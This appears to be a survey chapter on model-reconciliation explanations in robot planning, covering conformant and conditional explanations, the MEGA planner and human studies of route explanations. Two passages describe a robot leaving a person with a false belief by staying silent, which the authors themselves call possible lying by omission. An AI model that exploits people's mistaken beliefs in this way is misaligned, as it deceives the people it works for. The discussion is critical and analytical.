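The robot represents its uncertainty with an annotated model, which separates the preconditions and effects that the person certainly believes in from those they possibly believe in. It does the same for the facts in the starting state and the goal. In the example, "torso lowered" is a possible precondition of moving.

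An annotated model with k possible conditions covers 2^k ordinary models, one for each combination of those conditions. Each possible condition f has a probability p(f), and the probability of a model is the product of p(f) for the conditions it includes and 1 − p(f) for those it leaves out.

The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it makes the robot's plan optimal. If there is a 30% chance that the newcomer has read about the torso, Arm has a robustness of 0.7. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) likewise treats the robot's knowledge as certain and assigns probabilities to what the person believes, but it uses logic instead of planning models.

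Conformant explanations are related to the minimally monotonic explanations (MMEs) described earlier. An MME must remain valid whatever true facts the person learns later, while a conformant explanation must be valid whatever facts they may already know. If the robot is unsure about every difference between the two models, these requirements are the same, and the smallest conformant explanation is an MME.

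A robot that knew almost nothing about the person could mark every condition as possible, but Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their book that this is unlikely to produce short explanations. The guarantee also depends on the annotated model covering the person's real model.

### Why two models are enough

The robot could check an explanation against all 2^k models, but each check requires it to solve a planning problem. Sreedharan and colleagues use two extreme models instead:

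- M_max makes the goal as easy as possible to reach. It includes every possible starting fact and every fact that an action might make true. It leaves out the possible preconditions, the possible goals and the facts that an action might make false.
- M_min makes the goal as hard as possible to reach, by making the opposite choice each time.

If the robot's plan π is optimal in M_max and works in M_min, it is optimal in every model M_i that the annotated model covers. The reasoning has three steps:

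1. Any plan that works in M_i also works in M_max, because preconditions only require facts to be true and extra facts never get in the way. The best plan in M_i therefore can't be cheaper than the best plan in M_max.
2. If π works in M_min, it works in every M_i, at the same cost.
3. So C(π, M_i) = C(π, M_max) = C_min(M_max) ≤ C_min(M_i), which means that π is optimal in M_i.

The argument assumes that the robot knows what the person thinks each action costs. *Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017), an earlier version of the work, sets aside uncertainty about costs.

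The search for a minimally complete explanation then needs only small changes. It applies each update to both extreme models and stops when the plan passes both tests. Checking that the plan works in M_min is quick, so the robot solves one hard planning problem per set of updates. The saving grows with the number of models:

| Possible models | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate search for each model (seconds) | 11 | 42 | 196 | 936 |
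| Search with M_max and M_min (seconds) | 11 | 37 | 117 | 292 |

### An example with two uncertain facts

Suppose the robot in the damaged building can see three routes to a room. The corridor takes 3 moves, but rubble blocks it. A new opening in a wall gives a route of 4 moves, and a loop that everyone knows about takes 6. The robot goes through the opening. It doesn't know whether the commander has heard about the rubble or the opening, so there are four possible models:

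| What the commander knows about | Route they expect | Updates in the conformant explanation | Questions in the conditional explanation | Updates in the conditional explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Corridor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rubble only | Loop | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Opening only | Corridor | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | Opening | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A commander who knows only about the opening thinks both short routes are clear, so their model is M_max. A commander who knows only about the rubble thinks both are closed, so their model is M_min. Telling the commander about the rubble fixes M_max but leaves the robot's plan impossible in M_min. Telling them about the opening fixes M_min, but in M_max the corridor still looks shorter. The conformant explanation therefore needs both updates. If the four models are equally likely, the commander already knows one of the two facts on average.

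A conditional explanation avoids the redundancy by asking questions. It is a policy, a rule that determines whether the robot asks about an uncertain condition or gives an update at each point in the conversation. Here the robot asks about the rubble and the opening, then gives only the updates the commander lacks. The average number of updates falls from two to one, but the commander has to answer two questions, so the exchange averages three items instead of two. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if a question is less of a burden than a redundant update.

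Questions can shorten the explanation more when the person has a mistaken belief that makes the robot's plan look good. Suppose instead that two shorter routes run through the lobby, and rubble blocks both further along. The commander knows about the opening but not the rubble, and may wrongly think that the lobby is closed. If so, they already expect the robot to use the opening and need no explanation. Otherwise, they need to hear about both heaps of rubble.

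To decide whether to ask, the search counts a question as 1, plus the lower of the two answers' costs, plus γ times the higher. With γ = 1, asking about the lobby scores 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, so the robot gives the two updates straight away. With γ = 0.4, the value Sreedharan and colleagues used in their experiments, asking scores 1 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the robot asks.

If the commander thinks the lobby is closed, the robot says no more and leaves them with the false belief. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting what a person doesn't know in this way could count as lying by omission. They compare it to how people choose which of many reasons to give in an explanation.

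### What the computer tests found

Conditional explanations can take even longer to compute than conformant ones, so Sreedharan and colleagues also tried a faster "anytime" method. The robot guesses the uncertain parts of the person's model, finds an explanation that works under those guesses, and asks the person whether the guesses are right. If they aren't, the robot uses the answers to narrow the search.

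In their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues compared the three methods on 30 problems from the same three planning domains as the 2017 experiments. They again made each "human" model by random deletions, five this time, and then made the robot unsure about three conditions. A program answered the robot's questions. The averages and medians below are calculated from their results for individual problems:

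| | Conformant | Conditional | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Average number of updates | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Average total | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Median time (seconds) | 114 | 229 | 21 |
| Longest time (seconds) | 1,748 | 1,783 | 29 |

The average conformant explanation contained 3.7 updates, 1.7 of which concerned conditions the robot was unsure about and the person might already have known. The conditional method gave fewer updates than the conformant one on 17 problems and never gave more. But its total of updates and questions was higher on 19 problems and lower on four. The anytime method always finished within 30 seconds, but its explanations could be much longer than necessary. On one blocks problem it gave nine updates, while the conformant method gave two.

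Sreedharan and colleagues left conformant explanations out of the user studies in the 2021 article because they have the same formal properties as minimally complete explanations. A listener might still notice a difference, since only conformant explanations can include things the listener already knows. The researchers warn that this could annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

The closest evidence from human participants is a study by Soni and colleagues, in which explanations meant to satisfy every type of user worked less well than personalised ones.

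### One message for a whole group

An annotated model can also represent several people whose models the robot knows. Conditions that appear in everyone's model are marked certain, and conditions that appear in only some models are marked possible. A conformant explanation then works for the whole group.

Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that has to collect data at a location called P5. It first needs tools from a teammate inside the building, and a commander is following from outside. The robot's best plan is to meet the teammate at P4. The other two have different plans in mind because their maps are wrong:

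| Update | Commander needs it | Teammate needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The path from P1 to P9 is blocked | Yes | Yes |
| The path from P2 to P3 is clear | Yes | Yes |
| The path from P4 to P5 is clear | No | Yes |

A single message contains three updates, one of which the commander already knows. Separate messages would contain five updates, two for the commander and three for the teammate, all new to the recipient. Sreedharan and colleagues prefer a single message when separate explanations might be inconsistent, because teams rely on a shared understanding. They leave the choice to the designer, since it depends on the task and how the team works together.

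Merging people's models can also make the message longer than anyone needs. Suppose a shortcut has two locked doors. One person thinks only the first is open and another thinks only the second is, so neither expects the robot to take the shortcut. But both doors are open in M_max, which combines their beliefs, so the robot would have to explain that one of them is locked.

Robustness also means something different for a group. For one person, a robustness of 0.9 means a 10% chance that the explanation will fail, but for ten people with equal weight, it means that one of them will certainly still be puzzled.

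### Behaving explicably for several observers

A robot that relies on its behaviour alone needs a plan that suits every observer. A plan that is optimal in M_max and works in M_min would suit them all, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that there may be no such plan. In the building with three routes, no route is best in all four of the commander's possible models. An explanation can always solve this, if necessary by correcting every difference between the robot's model and the observers' models.

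The robot then has to compromise. Suppose three people are watching a robot that can take one of three corridors. The table shows the cost gap for each observer:

| Corridor | Observers 1 and 2 | Observer 3 | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

If the robot minimises the average gap, it goes left and greatly surprises observer 3. If it minimises the largest gap, it takes the middle corridor, which nobody expected. Minimising the average is reasonable when a little confusion does no harm. Minimising the largest gap matters more if a badly surprised person might step into the robot's path.

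Researchers who study legibility face the same choice. Yammanuru and colleagues give each observer a weight and add up the weighted scores, so a path can score well overall while giving one ally very little information. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, planned a restaurant robot's path to suit one customer's field of view. Other customers were worse at inferring the robot's goal from that path. Their field of view mattered more than their position relative to the target customer, so a robot can't assume that a path that suits one person will also suit people nearby.

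An average of cost gaps is useless if some observer thinks every available plan is impossible, because all the averages are then infinite. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, average probabilities instead. Their robot is unsure which model the person has, so it scores a plan by

Σ_M b(M) · P(π | M),

where b(M) is the probability that the person has model M, and P(π | M) is the probability that someone with that model would expect the plan π. A model in which the plan is impossible just adds nothing to the score.

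Hanni and Zhang also allow for people changing their minds as they watch. Their planner updates b(M) after every action, scores each action against what the person would expect by then, and averages the scores. An early action can therefore make later ones less surprising. In a simulation with 16 possible models of a robot stacking blocks, the estimated belief in the true model rose slowly over ten problems, because the models were so similar that any of them could account for the robot's actions.

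They then tested the method on 60 people, who followed the schedule of a taxi collecting four guests. Distant guests paid double. Participants began by thinking that traffic was light, when it was really heavy. Each group of 20 saw one schedule:

| | Most profitable | Explicable, with fixed beliefs | Explicable, with changing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests collected | 2 distant, 2 near | 4 distant | 1 distant, 3 near |
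| Payoff | 5.2 | −2.4 | 4.2 |
| Calculated explicability | 0.123 | 0.161 | 0.143 |
| What participants concluded about traffic | Mixed | Light | Heavy |

The schedule that accounted for changing beliefs earned nearly as much as the most profitable one and led people to the right conclusion about traffic. Participants reported a lower workload with it than with the most profitable schedule (p = 0.016). The evidence for a difference in workload from the other explicable schedule was weaker (p = 0.064).

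The study shows that people revise their model of a robot, in this case a taxi, as they watch it. It provides less evidence that they found the schedule explicable, because the explicability scores came from the formula and participants were asked about traffic and workload. It also covered only one task, with two possible beliefs and one person watching at a time.

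## When should the robot conform and when should it explain?

A robot can do some of what people expect and explain the rest. If its best plan needs a long explanation and the expected plan is very inefficient, a third plan may be fairly efficient and need only a short explanation. For example, after a software update, a robot could tell its user about one or two of its new abilities and keep doing everything else the old way.

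*Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a planner called MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm) that looks for compromises between conforming and explaining. The earlier search for a minimally complete explanation (MCE) starts from a fixed plan and looks for the updates that justify it, whereas MEGA chooses the plan and the explanation together. This helps even when the robot must follow an optimal plan, because there may be several optimal plans and one may be much easier to explain than the rest.

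### What MEGA minimises

MEGA looks for a plan π and a set of model updates E. The plan has to work in M^R, and it has to be optimal in the human's model after the updates. Among the pairs that meet both conditions, the robot chooses the one that minimises

|E| + α · (C(π, M^R) − C_min(M^R)),

where |E| is the number of updates and the expression in brackets is the plan's extra cost, meaning how much more it costs the robot than its best plan. The trade-off weight α works like an exchange rate. At α = 0.5, one update counts as much as 2 units of extra cost. A robot with a low α goes out of its way to avoid explaining, and a robot with a high α would rather talk.

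Zhang and colleagues' objective also weighs plan cost against the observer's expectations, but it allows plans that still surprise the observer somewhat. Under MEGA's conditions, the cost gap in the human's updated model is always zero, so the robot chooses only whether to achieve this by following a costlier plan or by explaining.

### One search for every weight

MEGA goes through the corrected versions of the human's model in the same order as the search for an MCE, fewest updates first, but does something different with each one:

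1. Find the model's optimal plans. Of those that work in M^R, pick the one that costs the robot least, and record its extra cost and the number of updates.
2. If the extra cost is zero, stop searching. Otherwise, go on to the next model.
3. Score the recorded pairs with the formula and choose the lowest.

The robot can stop searching at the first plan with no extra cost. Every model it hasn't examined has at least as many updates, and extra cost can't be negative, so no remaining model could score better.

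The weight α appears only in step 3, so the robot can do the slow part once and rescore the same list whenever α changes, for instance because its radio link has improved.

If α is high enough, the robot chooses an optimal plan with the shortest explanation that any optimal plan allows. Chakraborti and colleagues show that setting α to the total number of differences between the two models is always enough, assuming every suboptimal plan takes at least 1 unit more effort than an optimal one. At α = 0, the robot gives as few updates as possible, whatever the effort. A designer who wants this behaviour should still use a very small positive α, because at zero the formula can't distinguish between plans that need the same number of updates but different amounts of effort.

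Finding every optimal plan in every model takes a long time, so the researchers ran their experiments with an approximate version that checks only the first optimal plan found in each model. If that plan doesn't work in M^R, the search moves on, even if another plan that was just as good in the human's model would have worked. This version can therefore miss compromises, and it loses the guarantees.

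### Why the most explicable plan may still need explaining

Even a robot with α = 0 has to explain something if every plan the person thinks optimal fails in the robot's model. Fetch is in this position with the newcomer, so it gives the single update Arm (moving requires a tucked arm) at every value of α.

Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrate a case with a real choice. A Fetch robot in a damaged building has to photograph something, and rubble that it can't remove blocks the route the commander expects. It has two alternatives:

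- It can go through a passage that the collapse opened up. This is its cheapest route, but it takes three updates to explain: two about the new passage and one about the blocked route.
- It can clear the rubble from another corridor, which is hard work but needs only the update about the blocked route.

With a low α the robot clears the rubble, and with a high α it takes the new passage. Earlier explicable planners could not have fully produced the rubble-clearing behaviour, because they could not provide the one update that plan still required.

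### The rover and the Martian

In another example from the same paper, a Mars rover has received an upgrade that lets it carry rock and soil samples together. A Martian who has been spying on it from a cave still has an older, very cautious idea of how it works. The Martian thinks the rover must collect a soil sample whenever it collects a rock sample, and must send back data on both before it can take a picture.

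Suppose the rover is in position to photograph something. In its own model, it needs only one action, taking the picture. The plan that fits the Martian's model has six actions: sample the soil, send the soil data, empty the store, sample the rock, send the rock data and take the picture. To justify the short plan, the rover may have to correct six of the Martian's beliefs. A patient Martian might listen to all six corrections, but if the Martian is impatient, the rover may do better to collect some unnecessary samples.

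On problems of this kind the rover settled on the shortest explanation for its optimal plan once α reached 1. Below that, it saved updates by doing extra work. Chakraborti and colleagues ran the approximate version on three rover problems and on three problems with a robot bartender that can do with one hand what onlookers think takes two. The table gives the range over the three problems in each domain:

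| Differences between the models | 2 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover: updates given | 0–1 | 1–5 | 3–6 |
| Rover: time (seconds) | 1–8 | 6–126 | 53–1,062 |
| Bartender: updates given | 2 | 4–6 | 6 |
| Bartender: time (seconds) | 2–45 | 58–4,184 | 953–5,576 |

The robot takes a long time, an hour and a half, to plan a cocktail. But it does this planning before it acts, so a person who asks for an explanation gets it immediately.

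### Working out the trade-off

The paper also reports how many updates the robot gave and what its plans cost, on average, in a study where people judged its routes on maps of a damaged building. The last four columns here are calculated from those averages:

| Plan | Updates | Cost to the robot | Score | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable (optimal in the person's map) | 0 | 16 | 10.5α | **1.05** | 3.15 | 7.35 |
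| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α | 1.3 | **1.9** | 3.1 |
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The explicable plan beats the balanced one when 10.5α < 1 + 3α, or α is below about 0.13. The balanced plan beats the optimal one when 1 + 3α < 2.5, or α is below 0.5. So the robot conforms if it would accept more than 7.5 units of extra cost to save one update, takes its optimal plan if it would accept less than 2, and uses the balanced plan in between. Without the balanced plan, it would switch straight from conforming to explaining at α of about 0.24.

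These thresholds only illustrate how the formula behaves. The averages come from different sets of maps (124 for the optimal plans, 25 for the balanced ones and 40 for the explicable ones), so there may be no single map where the three options have these values.

A weighted sum of this kind also misses some reasonable compromises. Suppose the balanced plan cost 12 instead of 8.5. It would still have a lower cost than the explicable plan and need fewer updates than the optimal one, but its score would be 1 + 6.5α. That beats the explicable plan only if α is above 0.25, and the optimal plan only if α is below about 0.23. No value of α satisfies both conditions, so a designer who wanted this compromise couldn't get it by adjusting the weight.

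### Making explanation an action

MEGA searches through models and solves a planning problem for each one. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a single planning problem, in which telling the person something is an ordinary action with its own cost. The planner determines whether and when to include it. The resulting plan is "self-explaining" because some of its actions explain the others.

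One approach uses a combined model that tracks the actual state of the task, what the person believes that state to be, and a set of switches that record which corrections the person has received. The robot can perform an action only if it is possible in the robot's model, M^R, and the person believes it to be possible.

For Fetch, the combined version of "move" always requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, because the robot needs both. If the switch for Torso is on, it also requires the newcomer to believe that the torso is down. If Fetch has told the newcomer only about Torso, the newcomer doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowered the torso, so the planner can't use "move". The planner can fix this by adding another explanatory action, or avoid it by never mentioning the torso.

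An ordinary planner can solve the combined problem. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that finding a solution is PSPACE-complete, the same worst-case difficulty as ordinary planning. The proof covers plans that the person will think possible, but not necessarily optimal. To find plans the person will think optimal, the researchers have the planner check, whenever it reaches the goal, whether the person could think of a better plan given what they now know. If so, the planner rejects the solution.

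Their main example shows why the test matters. A robot has to get from P1 to P17. The commander wrongly thinks that P2–P3 is blocked and P16–P17 is clear. The robot's best route uses P2–P3, and telling the commander that P2–P3 is clear is enough to make the route look possible. But the commander would still wonder why the robot didn't go through P16, so the robot also has to explain that P16–P17 is blocked.

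The price of a message now plays the role of α. Dividing every cost by the price of one message turns the combined objective into MEGA's, with α equal to 1 divided by that price. Sreedharan and colleagues gave an ordinary move a cost of 10 and varied the price:

- At 1 per message, the robot gives both updates and takes its best route.
- At 100 per message, it gives only the update about P16–P17 and takes a costlier route through a door.
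- At 100 per message, and with the optimality test softened into a penalty, it takes the same route through the door and gives no updates at all.

In the last case the robot leaves the commander thinking there was a quicker way. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues generalise this by giving separate weights to the cost of the plan, the cost of communicating and any remaining inexplicability. MEGA corresponds to an unlimited penalty on the remaining inexplicability.

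A designer who never wants the robot to sacrifice efficiency can assign messages a very low cost. If all possible messages together cost less than the difference in cost between the robot's best plan and its next best, the robot always takes an optimal plan and gives the shortest explanation for it. With ten possible updates and actions that each cost 1, any message cost below 0.1 is low enough.

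### Actions that explain themselves

If the robot takes the route through the door, it doesn't have to explain that the door is unlocked. The commander thinks that the door is locked, and the robot can't open locked doors, so the commander learns that it was unlocked by seeing the robot open it. Sreedharan and colleagues call this an epistemic side effect, meaning that an action the robot performs for the task also changes what the observer believes. People often rely on this effect when they demonstrate a skill instead of describing it.

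In the combined model, a side effect is one more effect of the action. Opening the door makes both "the door is open" and "the person believes that the door was unlocked" true. Experts can write such effects by hand, or the designer can use a rule of thumb, such as assuming that people infer the condition when they see its result. Sreedharan and colleagues advise restricting the rule so that the robot's plan doesn't rely on an observer reasoning backwards over all of it.

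Fetch could also use a side effect. One of its minimally monotonic explanations is Arm and Tuck. A newcomer who watches the robot tuck its arm sees the torso go down at the same time and learns Tuck from that, so Fetch only has to mention Arm.

A robot's action can reveal a fact only if the person watches the robot carry out the plan, or a simulation of it. Someone who approves a list of actions on a screen doesn't see the door open. Even a person who is watching learns the fact only when the action happens, and until then may wonder why the robot is heading for a door they think is locked. If that would prompt them to intervene, it is worth sending a message in advance.

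### How fast it is

Sreedharan and colleagues compared their method with the approximate version of MEGA on 75 problems from five standard domains. They created the human's models by making random changes to the robot's, ten per model in three of the domains and five in the other two:

| Domain | Changes per model | Solved by combined planning | Average time (seconds) | Solved by model-space search | Average time (seconds) |
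|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 10 | 13 of 15 | 569 | 13 of 15 | 2,319 |
| Elevator | 10 | 15 of 15 | 59 | 1 of 15 | 3,382 |
| Satellite | 10 | 2 of 15 | 3,187 | 0 of 15 | 3,600 |
| Gripper | 5 | 5 of 15 | 2,302 | 6 of 15 | 2,094 |
| Driverlog | 5 | 4 of 15 | 2,740 | 2 of 15 | 3,159 |

The averages include the problems that a method failed to solve. The paper gives a time limit of 30 minutes, but a method that solved nothing has an average of 3,600 seconds, which implies that each failure counted as an hour.

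Combined planning solved 39 problems and model-space search solved 22. These counts somewhat understate combined planning's advantage, because it guarantees an optimal combination of plan and explanation and the approximate model-space search does not. Model-space search did better only in Gripper, which Sreedharan and colleagues attribute to the small number of model differences there. That can't be the whole reason, because Driverlog had just as few and combined planning did better on it. Combined planning still failed on nearly half of the problems, so neither method is ready for a robot that must decide while someone waits.

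### Trading words for legibility and predictability

A robot can make the same kind of trade when the observer doesn't know its goal. It can state the goal in one message instead of taking a detour that rules out the other goals, and it should do so whenever the message has a lower cost than the detour.

To be predictable, the robot needs a different kind of message, because the observer's model of it may need no correction. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the robot instead make a commitment, such as promising to perform certain actions in a certain order, whatever else it does in between.

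### What the objective leaves out

MEGA's formula counts the robot's effort and the length of the explanation, which is its only measure of the person's effort. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (2017), an earlier version of the work, describes the trade-off as "irrespective of the cognitive burden" on the person. The 2019 version uses length as a proxy for both the robot's burden of sending an explanation and the person's burden of understanding it.

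An explanation's length is a reasonable proxy for the effort of sending it, for example over a rover's poor radio link. It is a weak proxy for the effort of understanding it, since "the corridor is blocked" and "tucking the arm also lowers the torso" are one update each but the latter takes more thought. The formula also assumes that a person can accept a plan that is optimal in their model without any effort. But a person has to check a route to see that it is the best one, and participants in the 2019 study asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that the objective should include the difficulty of analysing both plans and explanations.

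*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* selects which of the plan's actions to tell the user about, and in what order, according to how much each one reduces the distance between the robot's model and the user's expectations. Unlike counting updates, this measures a message's effect rather than its length, but it still doesn't measure how hard the message is to understand.

The formula is also biased towards conforming because it leaves out two more things. First, it doesn't count the false beliefs a person is left with. A robot that clears the rubble from a corridor without saying anything incurs no penalty for its silence, but a commander who never hears about the blocked route may send a rescue worker down it. Second, it doesn't count future tasks. The robot incurs the extra plan cost every time it conforms, whereas a person who has understood an explanation may not need it again.

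The formula also ignores who is affected when the robot takes longer or uses more energy to behave as expected. A Mars rover uses its own time and energy, but if a robot bringing someone dinner takes ten extra minutes, that person waits ten minutes longer.

### Who sets the weight

In all of this work the designer chooses α. Chakraborti and colleagues say the choice should depend on the people the robot will work with, and that the robot may vary it with the situation, for instance by explaining more when it has more bandwidth. They also propose that the robot learn α from each person, because some participants in the same study asked for explanations far more often than others.

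Requests for explanations are an imperfect guide to how much people want them. In the study, participants lost points for an explanation and more for a wrong answer, so a cautious player had reason to ask even without much wish to understand the robot. Someone who rarely asks may be content with the robot's behaviour or too busy to question it, and a robot that learned α from requests alone would treat both people the same way.

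The designer may find it easier to choose how much extra work the robot should do to avoid interrupting someone once than to choose α, whose meaning is less plain. With the averages from the damaged building, the robot conforms if that amount is above 7.5 and takes its own best plan if it is below 2. A commander directing several teams might set it well above 7.5, and might set it close to zero on a quiet shift.

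## How do people respond to explanations and to plans that match their expectations?

MEGA relies on the assumptions that a person will accept the robot's plan after hearing a complete explanation and will need no explanation for an explicable plan. Chakraborti and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2019), using routes through the damaged building. Some participants took the robot's place and explained its routes, while others took the commander's place and judged them.

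### People who explain a plan

Each explainer saw an accurate map with the robot's route next to the teammate's map, which had rubble in the wrong places. For each of 12 routes, the explainers had to correct the teammate's map until it showed that the route would work and that no other route was better. Twelve participants received only these instructions, and another ten were also asked to use as little information as possible.

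The researchers then compared each answer with the explanations their algorithms would give. The first group mostly gave model patches, which correct every difference between the maps. The group that had to be brief mostly gave minimally complete explanations (MCEs). Chakraborti and colleagues had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked, but they report that this hypothesis failed. They suggest this was because the maps differed in only a few places and nobody was short of time.

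The instructions probably explain much of this pattern. Both groups had to show that the route was the best one, which plan patches don't always do, so it isn't surprising that few people gave them. The group that gave MCEs had been asked to be brief. The study shows that people can find a small complete explanation on a map, but not that they would look for one without being asked.

The researchers had also shown everyone how to mark corrections on a map, which largely fixed the form of the explanations in advance. Most participants agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain the routes, but they were less sure that corrections were sufficient, and many added written remarks. Some compared the cost of the route with that of an alternative the teammate might prefer. Others left out facts the teammate could infer from seeing the robot get through, much as the commander learns that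 a door was unlocked by watching the robot open it.

### People who judge a plan

The 27 participants in the commander's place were between 19 and 31 years old. They saw the same 12 buildings on a map that might be out of date, together with the robot's route. They had to decide whether the route was the best one or merely one that worked. If they were unsure, they could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or skip to the next building. Each choice affected their score:

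| Choice | Points |
|---|---|
| Judge the route correctly | +50 |
| Judge the route incorrectly | −20 |
| Ask for an explanation | −5 |
| Skip the map | 0 |
| Accept a route that is impossible | −400 |

All the routes were possible, but the participants didn't know that. Everyone received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 for a high score.

On six of the maps, the robot always took its own best route. Anyone who asked for an explanation received an MCE, a model patch or a plan patch, chosen at random. On the other six, the robot could also take an explicable route with an empty explanation, or a compromise route with a short one.

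Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for explanations were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". They recognised that the route was the best one after an MCE or a model patch, and they could tell when a plan patch showed only that the route worked. The paper presents the percentages in charts and reports no statistical tests, so it doesn't establish whether one type of explanation worked better than another.

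The accuracy results are weaker evidence than they look, because after an MCE or a model patch the correct answer was always that the route was the best one. A participant could give that answer every time and be right without following the explanation. The other answer could be correct only after plan patches, and only on four or five of the 12 maps (the paper gives both numbers). The claim that people can tell complete explanations from incomplete ones depends on those few maps.

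The results also leave out everyone who judged a route without asking for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) write that these people may have had a different model in mind from the map on the screen, in which case the theory would not apply to them. But leaving them out means the study has no group without explanations to compare against, so it can't show how much the explanations improved people's judgments.

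Another 2025 experiment did include such a group. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to work out why a simulated agent had run into a problem, by putting together an answer from lists of objects and verb phrases:

| Cause of the problem | Correct with an explanation | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
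| Something obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Someone had removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The explanations were not model reconciliation explanations, but the last row shows that an explanation can help a great deal and still leave most people with the wrong answer.

### When people ask for an explanation

The commanders asked for an explanation of the route about a third of the time when it was explicable, meaning already the best on their map, and about 60% of the time when it wasn't. If people behaved as the theory describes, they would never have asked in the first case and would always have asked in the second. Matching people's expectations reduced requests for explanation but did not end them.

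Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unneeded requests partly to caution, which their scoring rewarded. A correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking raised the expected score whenever an explanation would increase the chance of a correct answer by more than about 7 percentage points. Because participants could lose 400 points, asking was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that the route was impossible. Someone who asked about all 12 maps and judged them all correctly still scored 12 × 45 = 540, exactly enough for the top bonus payment.

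The researchers intended the scoring to imitate the high stakes of a rescue, where a commander might well check a route that looks fine. Someone watching a robot tidy a kitchen has much less to lose, so the share of unneeded requests may be lower.

Another proposed reason is that people are not perfect planners. Someone who can't tell whether a route is the best one may ask about it even when it is. The same limitation could explain why participants often didn't ask about routes that were inefficient according to their maps, since they may not have noticed the better route. Participants also knew that their map could be wrong, so some may have assumed that the robot had a good reason for its route. If growing trust had kept them from asking, requests for explanations might have become rarer as the study went on, but they did not.

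In an earlier version of the paper by Chakraborti and colleagues, from 2018, participants fell roughly into two groups, one that asked about most inexplicable routes and one that seldom did. This split led the researchers to propose that the robot learn α from each person, but with only 27 participants, the split could be due to chance.

The 2018 version also bases its request rates on more cases than the study could have produced. It counts 382 cases in which the route needed an explanation, 25 compromise routes and 40 explicable routes, for a total of 447, but 27 people who each saw 12 maps could have produced only 324. The published 2019 version gives no counts for these rates, so it is unclear how many cases the percentages are based on. If the figure of 40 explicable routes is right, "about a third" means roughly 13 requests. The averages for plan cost and explanation length in the last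 section are based on 189 cases, which is possible with 27 participants.

A newer study from another group also links surprise to wanting an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described six kitchen scenarios to 33 people from universities. In one, a user asks a robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and the robot walks past the cups and opens the dishwasher first. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. The odds of wanting one were 3.3 times as high for each extra point of surprise (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

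The fitted formula also gives odds of 0.22 × 3.3, or about 0.73, that people who were not surprised at all would ask about the behaviour, which is a probability of 42%. For people who chose 3 on the scale, the probability is 89%. Nobody in this study lost points for a wrong judgment, so a scoring penalty can't be the only reason people ask about behaviour they expected. But the researchers chose the action in every scenario because it was likely to be unexpected, and the 120 answers came from only 33 people.

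Wang and colleagues turned the finding into a rule for deciding when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists explains everything once. The lists are a very simple version of M^R_h, and the robot can keep separate ones for different users. However, the rule ignores the situation. Once a user has learned why the robot opens the dishwasher before it fetches the cups, the robot wouldn't explain doing so even when there were no cups to load.

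### Which explanations people prefer

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rate the usefulness of six explanations for each surprising action, from 1 to 5:

| What the robot mentions | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that led to the action | 4.38 |
| Those circumstances and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| Many of its current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
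| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher scenario, the key fact is that the robot can't open the door while holding something. A planner would write this as a precondition that the user's model lacks, so the best-rated explanation has much in common with an MCE. Participants also preferred the relevant facts alone to a long list of beliefs. The explainers in the damaged building, by contrast, gave every difference unless the researchers asked them to be brief. The studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that people may say more when explaining a plan than they would want to hear. Wang and colleagues report the average and spread of the ratings for each explanation, but no statistical test of the differences between them.

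In the formal theory, all explanations of the same length are equally good. In the two-page report *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) tested whether people also judge them equally good, using plans for transporting cargo. Participants preferred explanations about the effects of actions. A designer could account for this by giving updates about effects a lower penalty in the search.

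The preference for effects would help little in choosing an explanation for Fetch. Its MCE, Arm, is about a precondition. Both of its minimally monotonic explanations combine a precondition with Tuck, the only update about an effect, so the preference doesn't favour either one over the other.

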